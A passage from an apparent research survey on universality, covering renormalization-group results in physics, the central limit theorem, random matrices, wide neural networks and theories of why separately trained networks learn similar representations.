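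A second paper, *Cluster Representation of Renormalization Group Transformations* (Arz, 2026), follows the probability distributions themselves. Arz considers blocks of four spins on the square lattice. When three spins point one way and one the other, the block spin takes the minority's direction with probability a. If a is between 0 and ¼, every temperature above the critical one flows to independent spins and every temperature below it flows to full alignment, as physicists expect. If a is between ¼ and ½, every positive temperature flows to independent spins, so not every reasonable-looking rule works. The proof doesn't cover the simple majority rule (a = 0), or the critical point when a is between 0 and ¼.

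In *Tensor Renormalization Group Meets Computer Assistance*, Ebel, Kennedy and Rychkov (2025) proved that a tensor version of the flow converges if it starts close enough to the fixed point for independent spins. They hope to eventually construct a critical fixed point with a computer-assisted proof.

Mathematicians have had more success proving universality directly, mostly in two dimensions. Many of their results concern conformal invariance, meaning that large-scale statistics keep their form under any transformation that preserves angles, even one that stretches some regions more than others. In *Critical percolation in the plane*, a preprint written in 2001, Smirnov (2009) proved conformal invariance for percolation on the sites of a triangular lattice. The proof depends on an exact identity that uses the symmetry of that lattice, so it doesn't carry over to others. In *Universality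 of Ising spin correlations on critical doubly-periodic graphs*, Mahfouf (2025) proved that spin correlations in the Ising model have the same large-scale limit on all planar lattices that repeat in two directions.

Several more proofs appeared in 2026. In *Universality of Large-Scale Geometry For Critical Random-Cluster Models*, Hansen and Manolescu (2026) consider a family of models with a parameter q, which includes percolation at q = 1 and a version of the Ising model at q = 2. They proved that for every q from 1 to 4, the boundaries of large clusters have the same statistics on a wide class of repeating lattices, including the square, triangular and hexagonal ones. They turn one lattice into another by repeating an exact exchange of a triangle of bonds for a three-pointed star, and they show that the errors at large scales are small. This proves universality without using a flow to a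 fixed point, and they call the renormalization group "elusive from a rigorous point of view". The method needs specially chosen bond probabilities, so the result doesn't establish that universality survives arbitrary small changes to the couplings.

OpenAI has also claimed a proof of conformal invariance for bond percolation on the square lattice, in a preprint that Angel and colleagues mention. If the proof is right, Hansen and Manolescu's theorem extends the result, in the full plane, to all the lattices they cover, though they still describe the limit at q = 1 as conjectural. Anthropic proved an inequality implying that percolation has no infinite cluster at its critical point in two or more dimensions, and OpenAI then claimed to have proved the same for a much wider range of graphs. Without an infinite cluster at the critical point, the transition is continuous, which is necessary for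 the usual critical exponents but doesn't show that different lattices share them.

A few proofs do use the renormalization group. In 2012 Alessandro Giuliani, Rafael Greenblatt and Vieri Mastropietro used it to prove that adding weak extra interactions to the two-dimensional Ising model leaves the large-scale limit of its energy correlations unchanged. This result is much closer to what the physical argument claims, but it covers only small changes to a model that Onsager had already solved.

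Nobody has proved that the Ising exponents are universal in three dimensions, the case that matters for most real magnets and fluids. *A random walk approach to high-dimensional critical phenomena* (2026) still treats as conjecture the claim that the Ising model is in the same universality class as the φ⁴ model, in which the spins can take any real value. Few physicists doubt it, because the calculated exponents of different models agree so closely.

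### What the explanation consists of

Philosophers disagree about which part of this theory explains universality. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice ask how a model as crude as the Ising model can explain anything about a real fluid. The usual answer is that the two share the features that matter, but Batterman and Rice argue that listing shared features doesn't explain why those features are enough or why the others make no difference. In their view, the explanation is the demonstration that the other details are irrelevant.

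Marc Lange objected in 2015 that, on this account, if the Ising model explains the fluid because they belong to the same class, the fluid should explain the Ising model equally well, which seems wrong. A defender could answer that the flow explains the behaviour of both, but then the Ising model is only a member of the class that is convenient for calculation. Lange also argued that the account risks becoming the view it opposes, because belonging to the same class is itself a shared feature.

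Alexander Reutlinger made a similar point in 2017, arguing that the renormalization group does explain universality through what the systems have in common. His earlier work from 2014 agrees with Batterman that the explanation isn't causal, but for a different reason. Many causal explanations also leave out detail, but Reutlinger argues that this one is noncausal because its force comes from mathematical operations that don't represent causes. Grouping spins into blocks, for example, doesn't correspond to any physical process in a magnet. The couplings do represent physical interactions, however, and changing their symmetry or range can change the exponents. Philosophers who understand causes as things one could intervene on may therefore still count part of the explanation as causal.

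The disagreement over shared features seems to be partly about emphasis, since knowing that only a few features matter is the same as knowing that the rest don't. But Batterman and Rice are right that a list of shared features isn't enough by itself. The non-uniform lattice in the worked example matches the square lattice in dimension, symmetry and interaction range, but has a different ν. We have to analyze the flow to find out whether a list of features is complete.

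Alexander Franklin argues in *On the Renormalization Group Explanation of Universality* (2018) that the field-theoretic version of the theory explains universality, but the version that blocks spins on a lattice does not. In the field-theoretic version, physicists describe a system by a smoothly varying field, write down the energy terms that its symmetry allows, and work out which are relevant. The worked example partly supports his argument, because a formula for one coupling on one lattice can't show that a fluid has the same exponent.

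Blocking can cover different lattices if one keeps more couplings. The triangular lattice is a square lattice with an extra bond across each square, so a single space of couplings can include both. A real fluid has no lattice, though, so Franklin's objection is harder to answer there. The field-theoretic version also has a gap, because physicists usually justify the step from molecules to a smooth field by symmetry instead of deriving it. In either version, the systems need a common space of descriptions before one can ask whether they flow to the same fixed point, and the same would be true of neural networks.

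## Other results called universality in mathematics and computing

"Universality" has two different meanings in mathematics and computing. In probability theory, as in physics, it means that a result is the same in every case, while in computing it means that one machine can handle every case. The claim that separately trained networks learn the same features resembles only the first meaning. Both meanings appear in results about neural networks, so they are easy to confuse.

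### The central limit theorem as a flow

According to the central limit theorem, the distribution of a sum of many independent random numbers approaches a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, almost regardless of the distribution the numbers are drawn from. Jona-Lasinio, in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, derives it with the same two steps as the Ising flow. The first step, which corresponds to blocking, adds two independent numbers drawn from a distribution with mean zero. The second step, rescaling, divides their sum by √2. The result has a new distribution, and the next round applies the same steps to two independent numbers drawn from it. After n rounds, the result combines 2^n of the original numbers.

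The easiest way to follow the flow is through cumulants, a list of numbers that describe a distribution's shape. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth roughly how heavy its tails are compared with a Gaussian's. All of a Gaussian's cumulants after the second are zero. Cumulants of independent numbers add, so adding two copies doubles each cumulant. Dividing a number by √2 divides its k-th cumulant by 2^(k/2). One round therefore gives

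κ_k′ = 2^(1 − k/2) κ_k

Under this rule, the variance stays the same, the third cumulant shrinks to 0.71 of its value, and the fourth shrinks to half. The table applies the rule to a coin toss that gives +1 or −1, and to the waiting time for a random event, shifted to have mean zero. *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations* (Ashworth, Liò and Caso, 2025) uses the rule to test whether small networks can learn a renormalization step.

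| | Variance | Third cumulant | Fourth cumulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Coin toss after 10 rounds | 1 | 0 | −0.002 |
| Waiting time | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Waiting time after 10 rounds | 1 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

In the language of the renormalization group, the third and higher cumulants are irrelevant. The mean is relevant because it grows by a factor of √2 each round, so one has to set it to zero first, as an experimenter tunes a magnet to its critical temperature. The variance is marginal, so there is a line of fixed points, one Gaussian for each variance. This flow needs no approximation, unlike most flows in physics. The cumulant argument assumes that all the cumulants are finite, but mathematicians have proved the central limit theorem for any distribution with a finite variance.

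If the variance is infinite, the flow leads to a fixed point other than the Gaussian. One example is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average of two independent draws has the same distribution as a single draw. These fixed points belong to a family called stable distributions. Each has a number α, with 0 < α ≤ 2, and the rescaling divides by 2^(1/α) instead of √2. The Cauchy distribution has α = 1 and the Gaussian has α = 2. There are therefore several universality classes, and the weight of a distribution's tails determines which one it belongs to.

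The theorem also fails when the numbers depend on each other strongly enough, as happens at a critical point. In a magnet well above its critical temperature, distant spins are nearly independent, and the sum of the spins in a large block is close to Gaussian. At the critical temperature, the fluctuations of this sum grow faster than the square root of the number of spins. Jona-Lasinio works this out for a model in which spins interact in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, and so on. At the model's critical temperature, one has to divide the sum by more than the square root of the number of spins to get a finite limit, which may or may not be Gaussian. Physicists therefore needed new limit theorems for critical points, and Jona-Lasinio writes that a general theory of them is still missing.

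### Random matrices and period doubling

A symmetric matrix stretches vectors along certain special directions by factors called its eigenvalues. Suppose the matrix is filled with independent random numbers, and its eigenvalues are rescaled so that the average gap between neighbours is one. As the matrix grows, the distribution of the gaps approaches the same curve whether the entries are coin tosses, Gaussians or something else. Very small gaps are rare, since the probability density of a small gap s is proportional to s if the entries are real, and to s² if they are complex with the corresponding symmetry. The universality class therefore depends on the symmetry, as it does for magnets.

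Eugene Wigner introduced these matrices into physics in the 1950s as a model of the energy levels of heavy nuclei. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, calls the gaps "a surprisingly good match" for the emission spectra of heavy atoms. Around 2010, Terence Tao and Van Vu, and a separate group led by László Erdős and Horng-Tzer Yau, proved universality for large classes of matrices with independent entries. These proofs don't explain why a nucleus, whose energy levels come from definite forces, should behave like a random matrix.

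Mitchell Feigenbaum's constants, from 1975, concern repeated calculation instead of randomness. If we repeatedly replace a number x between 0 and 1 with r x(1 − x), and r is a little below 3, x settles to one value. Above 3 it alternates between two values, above 3.4495 it cycles through four, above 3.5441 through eight, and above 3.5644 through sixteen. The gaps between these thresholds are 0.4495, 0.0946 and 0.0203, each between four and five times smaller than the one before. The ratio of successive gaps approaches 4.669.

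Replacing the formula with r sin(πx) changes the thresholds but not the limiting ratio, which is the same for a wide class of smooth maps whose graph has a single peak shaped like a parabola. A flatter peak, shaped like a fourth power, gives about 7.28. The explanation is again a flow, in which each round applies the map twice and magnifies the region around its peak. The single relevant deviation grows by a factor of 4.669 each round. Oscar Lanford proved the existence of the fixed point in 1982 with the help of a computer, and Mikhail Lyubich and others later proved the result for a much wider class of maps. Feigenbaum's constants are about as close to critical exponents as anything outside physics, and the proof of their universality is more complete than the one for three-dimensional magnets.

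### Machines and networks that can do anything

In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of rules. A universal machine can read a description of any other such machine from its tape and then do what that machine would do. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory. Universality of this kind does not require two computers to run the same program, or two programs that sort the same list to use the same method.

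The universal approximation theorem is a similar result for neural networks. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs and any tolerance ε greater than zero, there is a network with one layer of hidden neurons whose output is within ε of the function everywhere on that set. The theorem doesn't limit how many neurons this takes, and it doesn't imply that training will find the right weights.

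It also leaves open which features the network uses. Suppose a network has to output 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two hidden neurons that replace negative values with zero are enough. A "difference" network can use neurons that compute a − b and b − a, and add their activations. A "counting" network can use neurons that compute a + b and a + b − 1, and subtract twice the second activation from the first.

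| Inputs (a, b) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations, difference network | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Hidden activations, counting network | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Output of either network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both networks are correct on every input, but their hidden layers represent different information. The counting network has a neuron that is active only when both inputs are 1. No direction in the difference network's hidden layer represents this, because its activations are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Only the difference network represents which of the two inputs is 1. Training might still favour one solution, but showing this would require studying training. If anything, the universal approximation theorem makes agreement between networks more surprising, since a more flexible network usually has more ways to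 compute the same function.

### Wide networks with random weights

Before training, a network's weights are random, so its output on a given input is a random number. In a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, the output is a sum of n terms, each a weight times an activation. If the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance proportional to 1/n, the output becomes Gaussian as n grows, by the central limit theorem. The outputs on any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, so the network becomes a random function called a Gaussian process. Radford Neal showed this in the 1990s. A Gaussian process with mean zero depends only on its kernel K(x, x′), the covariance between its values at inputs x and x′.

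Deeper networks are harder to analyse because all the neurons in a layer depend on the same neurons in the layer before. Hanin's proof first holds the earlier layer fixed, which makes the neurons in the next layer independent and nearly Gaussian. Their covariance is an average over the neurons of the earlier layer. These neurons are only weakly dependent, so the average settles down to a definite value as the layer gets wider. Repeating the argument for each layer gives

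K_(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = C_b + C_W E[σ(u) σ(v)]

Here σ is the activation function, the rule that each neuron applies to its sum, and u and v are Gaussian variables with covariances given by K_ℓ. C_W and C_b set the variances of the weights and the biases, respectively, where biases are constants added to each neuron's sum.

Hanin proved that the limit is Gaussian for any weight distribution with mean zero and finite moments. This universality doesn't extend to the biases, which must be Gaussian because each neuron has only one, so nothing averages out. The distribution of the first layer's weights also still affects the kernel, because the number of inputs stays fixed. *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (2021) shows that the limit can instead be a stable process if the weights have infinite variance. *Large-width asymptotics for ReLU neural networks with α-Stable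 initializations* (2022) states that every individual weight's contribution vanishes in the Gaussian limit, but some heavy-tailed weights continue to matter and can represent "hidden features".

It is less clear how wide a network has to be to come close to the Gaussian limit. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Ross, 2025) bounds the distance from that limit for general weights. With one hidden layer of n neurons, the bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6), but with three such layers it shrinks only as n^(−1/216), so going from one neuron per layer to a million would reduce it by just 6%. The real distance may shrink much faster, since the corresponding bounds for Gaussian weights shrink as n^(−1/2) or better. For general weights, though, the proof gives little assurance that deep networks of practical size are close to the limit.

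This universality concerns the distribution from which networks are drawn. Two wide random networks drawn from the same distribution generally compute different functions. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) notes that the literature almost always fixes the inputs and varies the weights, whereas interpretability researchers study the weights of one particular network. However, two wide random networks of the same design have nearly the same kernel, so inputs that are similar in one are similar in the other, even though their individual neurons are unrelated. Comparing their whole representations could therefore show them to be almost identical even before training.

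### Universality classes of activation functions

The equation for K is a flow in which each layer corresponds to a round of blocking. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, based on research with Hanin, Roberts and Yaida (2021) use this flow to sort activation functions into universality classes. With most choices of C_b and C_W, small differences between inputs either grow or shrink exponentially from layer to layer. They call a network critical if the differences do neither. This requires two conditions, one for differences in the size of an input and one for differences in its direction. Together, the conditions fix C_b and C_W, much as a critical point fixes the temperature.

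ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, belongs to the scale-invariant class. It is critical at C_b = 0 and C_W = 2, a setting that engineers already used and called Kaiming initialization. At this setting, the variance K of a neuron's sum is the same in every layer. The functions tanh and sin belong to a different class, made up of functions that equal zero at zero and have a nonzero slope there. In this class, K falls towards zero, generally in proportion to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers.

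The sine function gives an easy example. It is critical at C_b = 0 and C_W = 1, and the average of sin² over a Gaussian of variance K is (1 − exp(−2K))/2, so the flow is

K′ = ½(1 − exp(−2K))

If K starts at 1, it is 0.084 after ten layers, and if it starts at 5, it is 0.086, so the size of the input has little effect by then. In a critical ReLU network, the two values would still be 1 and 5. At large depth, K is close to 1/ℓ for sin and 1/(2ℓ) for tanh, so the two functions have the same exponent but different constant factors, as in physics.

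SWISH and GELU, two smoothed versions of ReLU, have fixed points that attract K from one side and repel it on the other. Sigmoid and softplus have no critical setting. The same flow also shows how quickly networks of finite width depart from the Gaussian limit. The leading relative correction is about 5ℓ/n for ReLU and 2ℓ/(3n) for tanh. For a network with 20 layers of 1,000 neurons, that is about 10% for ReLU and a little over 1% for tanh. The correction grows with depth in both classes, so it is relevant.

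The parallel with physics is unusually close here, since there are fixed points, exponents and parameters to tune. Roberts and Yaida derive the classes by a physicist's calculation and put "intuition above formality", so their result is not a theorem of the kind Hanin proved. Networks in the same class share only the way signals spread through them before training, and need not have any features in common.

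### What happens in training

The Gaussian limit can survive training, but only if the features hardly change. With the usual scaling, every weight in a very wide network makes a negligible contribution to the output. This is why the details of the weight distribution average out. It also means that training can change the output substantially by changing every weight very slightly. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

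f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

In the infinite-width limit, training amounts to fitting a linear model whose inputs are the fixed derivatives ∇f(x; θ₀). The inner products of these derivatives for pairs of inputs x make up the neural tangent kernel, which stays constant during training. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) covers the theorem that the trained network matches the trained linear model. This match is very useful for proving that training succeeds, but the hidden layers keep essentially the features that the random initial weights gave them. Roberts and Yaida calculate that one training step changes the sums in the last hidden layer by an amount whose mean and variance both shrink as 1/n, where n is the width. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022) describes the limit as "too rigid" to capture the learning of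 data-dependent features.

This limit can't explain why several image classifiers all have curve detectors, since random weights alone are unlikely to produce a whole family of them. Roberts and Yaida get some feature learning by adding corrections for finite width, but their method works only while the ratio of depth to width is small, so the corrections are modest. *Renormalization Redux*, a post on using physics in interpretability, proposes extending such methods to networks with richer features. According to its authors' comments on the post, Gaussian models capture only correlations in the data, and it is "a big accident" that such models can learn MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

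Wide networks can learn features under a different scaling. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews mean-field limits, in which the output is divided by n, the number of neurons, instead of √n, and the learning rate is adjusted to match. Individual neurons must then move a long way to change the output. In a network with one hidden layer, the population of neurons follows a deterministic equation that depends on the data, the activation function and the starting distribution. Two sufficiently wide networks with different random seeds should therefore end up with nearly the same population of neurons.

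This result comes closest of any in this section to the hypothesis about features. But the agreement is between networks trained from different random seeds, and changing the data or activation function would generally change the population. The network approaches the same final population from any starting distribution if random noise is added to each training step and some further assumptions hold. Huang and Deng stress that this noise differs from the noise in ordinary training. Related methods cover deeper networks, but their equations are much harder to solve.

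### The meanings compared

The table puts these results next to the two claims that the report compares.

| Result | What can vary | What stays the same, or what is possible | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical exponents | Material and most microscopic details | Exponents near the critical point | Measured and calculated; proved for some models, mostly two-dimensional |
| Central limit theorem | Distribution of the independent numbers | Gaussian shape of the rescaled sum | Proved for finite variance |
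| Random matrices | Distribution of the entries | Statistics of rescaled eigenvalue gaps | Proved for large classes of matrices, but not for nuclei |
| Feigenbaum's constants | Formula of the map | Limiting ratio of 4.669 | Proved for a wide class of maps |
| Turing's universal machine | Program | Can imitate any other Turing machine | Proved |
| Universal approximation | Target function | Some network comes within any given tolerance | Proved |
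| Wide random networks | Distribution of the weights after the first layer | Gaussian distribution over functions | Proved for finite moments and Gaussian biases |
| Classes of activation functions | Activation function within a class | How signals change with depth in untrained networks | Calculated |
| Mean-field limit | Seed | Population of trained neurons | Proved under restrictive assumptions, mainly for one hidden layer |
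| Universality hypothesis about features | Seed, design, data and task | Learned features and circuits | Disputed |

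## Theories that trace similar features to shared data and objectives

The simplest explanation for similar features is that separately trained networks fit similar data under similar objectives. Photographs are full of edges, for example, so a network that classifies photographs needs some way to detect them. If this explanation is right, networks with more similar data and objectives should learn more similar features. But two networks can use the same information and still represent it differently, so how much similarity the explanation predicts is less obvious.

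### Edge filters from photographs

The explanation works best for Gabor filters, the striped edge detectors in the first layer of most vision networks. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images* (1996), Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained such filters from photographs without a deep network. They took small patches of natural scenes and approximated each patch I as a sum of patterns φ_i from a learned dictionary, with weights a_i. They chose the patterns and weights to minimise

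Σ (I − Σ_i a_i φ_i)² + λ Σ_i S(a_i)

The first term of the objective sums the reconstruction error over the pixels. The second favours a few large weights over many small ones, much like the sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder. The resulting patterns were small, oriented stripes. The same method recovered different components from artificial images built from those components, so the stripes reflect structure in photographs.

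Learned features also depend on the objective. Principal component analysis finds the patterns that account for most of the variance, without favouring sparsity. On patches of photographs, it produces waves that extend across the whole patch, because the statistics of photographs are about the same at every position. An objective that favours sparsity produces local edge filters from the same data.

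### Degrees of agreement

Let f(x) and f′(x) be the activation vectors of two networks for the same input x. The table lists three ways they could be related, from the closest match to the loosest.

| How f′ differs from f | What the networks share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Order and signs of the neurons | The feature each neuron represents | Only the labelling |
| Rotation | All similarities between inputs | Which properties line up with neurons |
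| Invertible linear map | Everything a weighted sum of activations can read out | Similarities between inputs as well |

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) sorts theorems about representations by which of these relations they establish. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, but a linear map may not. For example, doubling the second coordinate of the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) widens the angle between them from 45° to 63°. Each neuron's activations over N inputs form a list of N numbers, and a linear map between two networks preserves the subspace these lists span, even though the lists themselves differ.

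If a rotation or a linear map relates two networks' representations, every direction in one has a counterpart in the other, but the map does not determine which directions are features. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) organizes these and other criteria for similarity between representations into a lattice, and argues that the training procedure and the objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet.

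### Many tasks, large capacity and simplicity

The best-known version of the shared-data explanation comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks converge on a common statistical model of the world behind their data, partly because they found that more capable models represent inputs more alike. They suggest three causes:

- Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ.
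- If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it.
- Deep networks favour simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly.

The argument from many tasks constrains what information a network must represent more than the form that information takes. The next layer can usually undo a rotation or stretch, so each good representation has many equally good variants. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) makes the condition on tasks more precise by proving that convergence can occur if the tasks together span the underlying representation of the data. The variety of tasks therefore matters as well as their number.

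The capacity argument requires that there be one best representation, or at least very few. A larger network also has more ways to fit the same data, which is why Huh and colleagues add the bias towards simplicity. This bias could select a single representation, but only if simplicity is defined in a way that ranks the variants. The three causes are also hard to test separately on existing models, because larger models usually train on more data and more tasks.

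Huh and colleagues do derive an exact result for an idealised case. They consider a network that learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs chosen at random. With enough data and capacity, the best such network satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which is positive if they occur together more often than by chance. Suppose one network is trained on images and another on text, and every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and one text. The probabilities are then the same for both networks, and so are the inner products, which measure the similarity between inputs. The two networks' representations can therefore differ only by a rotation.

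Real images and captions do not correspond in this way. Huh and colleagues point out that a description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what a viewer sees, and that a picture cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect the information that the two sources share to limit agreement. They also note that AI researchers tend to favour similar designs, often ones that suit the same hardware and imitate human reasoning. Some of the agreement between current models may reflect those choices rather than the data.

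### The circle of months

For some groups of words, one can calculate the geometry that these statistics produce. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses word embeddings to explain why language models tend to arrange the months in a circle. Word embeddings are an older and simpler kind of model that learns one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. Earlier work showed that the inner products of these vectors approximate a matrix M, whose entries are close to the pointwise mutual information of each pair of words.

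Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the number of months between them, counted around the year. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, and they find that it describes Wikipedia well. Number the months from 0 to 11 and write the entry for months i and j as c(i − j). Each row of the matrix is then the previous row shifted by one place. Multiplying such a matrix by a wave with k cycles per year returns the same wave, scaled by a factor λ_k:

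Σ_j c(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λ_k cos(2πki/12)

λ_k = Σ_d c(d) cos(2πkd/12)

The sine wave with the same k has the same factor. These waves are the principal components of the month vectors, and λ_k determines how large each one is. For example, the entry could be 1 for a month paired with itself and halve with each month of separation, down to 1/64 for months half a year apart.

| Cycles per year, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
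|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ_k | 2.95 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The wave with k = 0 is the same for every month, so it disappears when one subtracts the average vector. The largest remaining pair has k = 1 and gives month j the coordinates

√(1.98/6) × (cos(2πj/12), sin(2πj/12))

This is a circle of radius 0.575 with the months in calendar order. It accounts for 44% of the remaining variance. The faster waves add ripples in other dimensions, and the pair with k = 2 has a radius of 0.405. Any other values of c(d) with the same symmetry would give the same waves in different proportions. The circle is the largest component only if the slowest wave has the largest factor, as it does when co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance.

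The prediction matches word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. The same approach gives an open curve for historical years and something like a map for the US states. Karkada and colleagues then deleted all co-occurrences between months from the matrix. They left May out of the analysis, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the other months in a circle. Other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". Adding a few strongly seasonal words restored the order of the months, but adding number words did not.

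This is unusually direct evidence that data determine the geometry of a representation, although the proof covers only word embeddings. The result predicts the plane that contains the circle and the similarities between months, but not individual axes. The cosine and sine waves have equal λ, so any rotation of the circle within its plane is an equally good solution. One network could have a neuron that separates January from July, and another a neuron that separates March from September, but both would share the whole circle, which no single direction can represent.

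### When training determines a representation

Identifiability theory asks more generally what the data determine. A representation is identifiable up to a linear map if every network that minimises the loss has the same representation apart from such a map. The basic result, which Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues published in 2021, applies to the last layer of a classifier or language model. Such a network assigns a vector g(y) to each label or next word y, and calculates probabilities from inner products:

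p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

For any two labels y and y₀,

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

If two networks give the same probabilities, the right-hand sides must also be equal. With m neurons in the layer, m labels besides y₀ give m linear equations, and solving them yields f(x) = A f′(x) for a fixed matrix A. This requires m labels whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, which is a mild condition for a language model such as GPT-2, with about 50,000 possible next words and far fewer neurons per layer.

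This result relates two networks to each other but not to the world. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that ordinary classification can recover the variables that generated the data. They assume that each input comes from a hidden point z on a sphere, through a function that never maps two points to the same input. Each class c has a central vector v_c, and its points scatter around that vector with density proportional to exp(κ v_c · z), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. If the classes are equally common, the true log-odds between classes c and c′ are

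κ (v_c − v_c′) · z

A network whose last layer has weights w_c produces log-odds of β(w_c − w_c′) · f(x) between classes c and c′, where β is a scale factor. At the global minimum of the loss, these match the true log-odds for every pair of classes. If the class vectors are spread out enough, f(x) must then be a linear function of z.

This argument depends little on the labels, so two networks that sort the same images into different classes could both recover the hidden variables z, provided that both sets of classes meet the assumptions. It is therefore one of the few arguments that could explain why networks trained on different tasks learn similar features. However, the assumptions are strong, and they are hard to check on real images because the hidden variables are unknown.

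Even in simulations that satisfied the theorem's assumptions about the data, recovery was sometimes poor. With five hidden variables, 100 classes and κ = 10, a linear map from the network's representation explained 99.8% of the variance in z. This fell to 82% with twenty variables, and to 65.5% with five variables and κ = 50. The theorem assumes perfect training on unlimited data, whereas these networks were trained on 1,000 samples. On photographs, Reizinger and colleagues could decode most of the properties that human annotators had marked, such as texture and shape, better than chance. This is compatible with the theorem but much weaker than full linear recovery.

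A linear map leaves the subspace intact but can change the similarities. Consistent with this, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models share the overall structure that their representations span but agree much less under stricter comparisons of distance.

### Near-equal outputs

Two networks trained separately never have exactly the same outputs, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues show in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that the basic identifiability result can fail completely when the outputs are only nearly the same. They measure the difference between outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average difference in log-probabilities, with each label weighted by its probability. Minimising the usual training loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the true distribution.

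The measure's weakness is that unlikely labels barely affect it. Suppose two networks both assign a probability of 99.9% to "cat" for the same picture. One gives 0.09% to "dog" and 0.01% to "truck", and the other does the reverse. The KL divergence is only 0.0018, but the logarithm of the ratio of the "dog" probability to the "truck" probability is 2.2 in the first network and −2.2 in the second. The proof above uses those logarithms to determine the representation.

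Nielsen and colleagues build pairs of networks that exploit this. In a two-dimensional version, the label vectors lie around a circle, each input lies close to the vector of its own label, and the second network has the labels in a different order. Lengthening the label vectors makes both networks more confident. As the length goes from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between them falls from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linear maps of each other, never rises above 0.001.

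Trained networks can perform almost equally well and still have dissimilar representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with a last layer of only two dimensions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. However, the two networks' outputs were not nearly equal, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

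A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), proves that two networks' representations are close to linear maps of each other if their logits, the scores before conversion to probabilities, are close on average. A small KL divergence between the networks' predictions also implies that the logits are close if no label's probability falls below some τ, but the bound on the squared logit distance is then 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 possible words, τ is at most 1/50,000, and the multiplier is over 20 million. The ordinary training loss therefore gives almost no guarantee of similar representations, and any agreement between real networks must depend on something else about how they train.

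### Selection by training noise

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, identify one such influence by studying deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear step. Researchers often use these networks because they are exactly solvable. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare the networks' role to that of the Ising model in physics.

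Most of the best solutions for such a network are not aligned with each other. If W₂W₁ is the right product of two weight matrices, so is (W₂T)(T⁻¹W₁) for any invertible T, and the hidden layer can take any linearly related form. But training normally computes each step from a small random batch of examples. With a small learning rate η, the noise from this has approximately the effect of adding a second term to the loss:

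average loss + η × average squared gradient

Among solutions with equal loss, training then prefers those with small gradients on individual examples.

A network with two inputs shows how this selects a representation. It has to output x₁ and x₂, its training targets contain random noise, and its hidden neurons have activations h₁x₁ and h₂x₂. A second network has the same task but receives 4x₂ in place of x₂. If the inputs and the noise all have variance 1, the average squared gradient is proportional to

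S(1/h₁² + 1/h₂²) + 2(h₁² + h₂²)

S is 2 for the first network and 1 + 4² = 17 for the second. The minimum has h₁ = h₂ for any S, so both hidden layers represent the two inputs in equal proportion. Weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, would instead give proportions of 1:1 in the first network and 1:2 in the second, so the similarities between inputs would differ between the networks.

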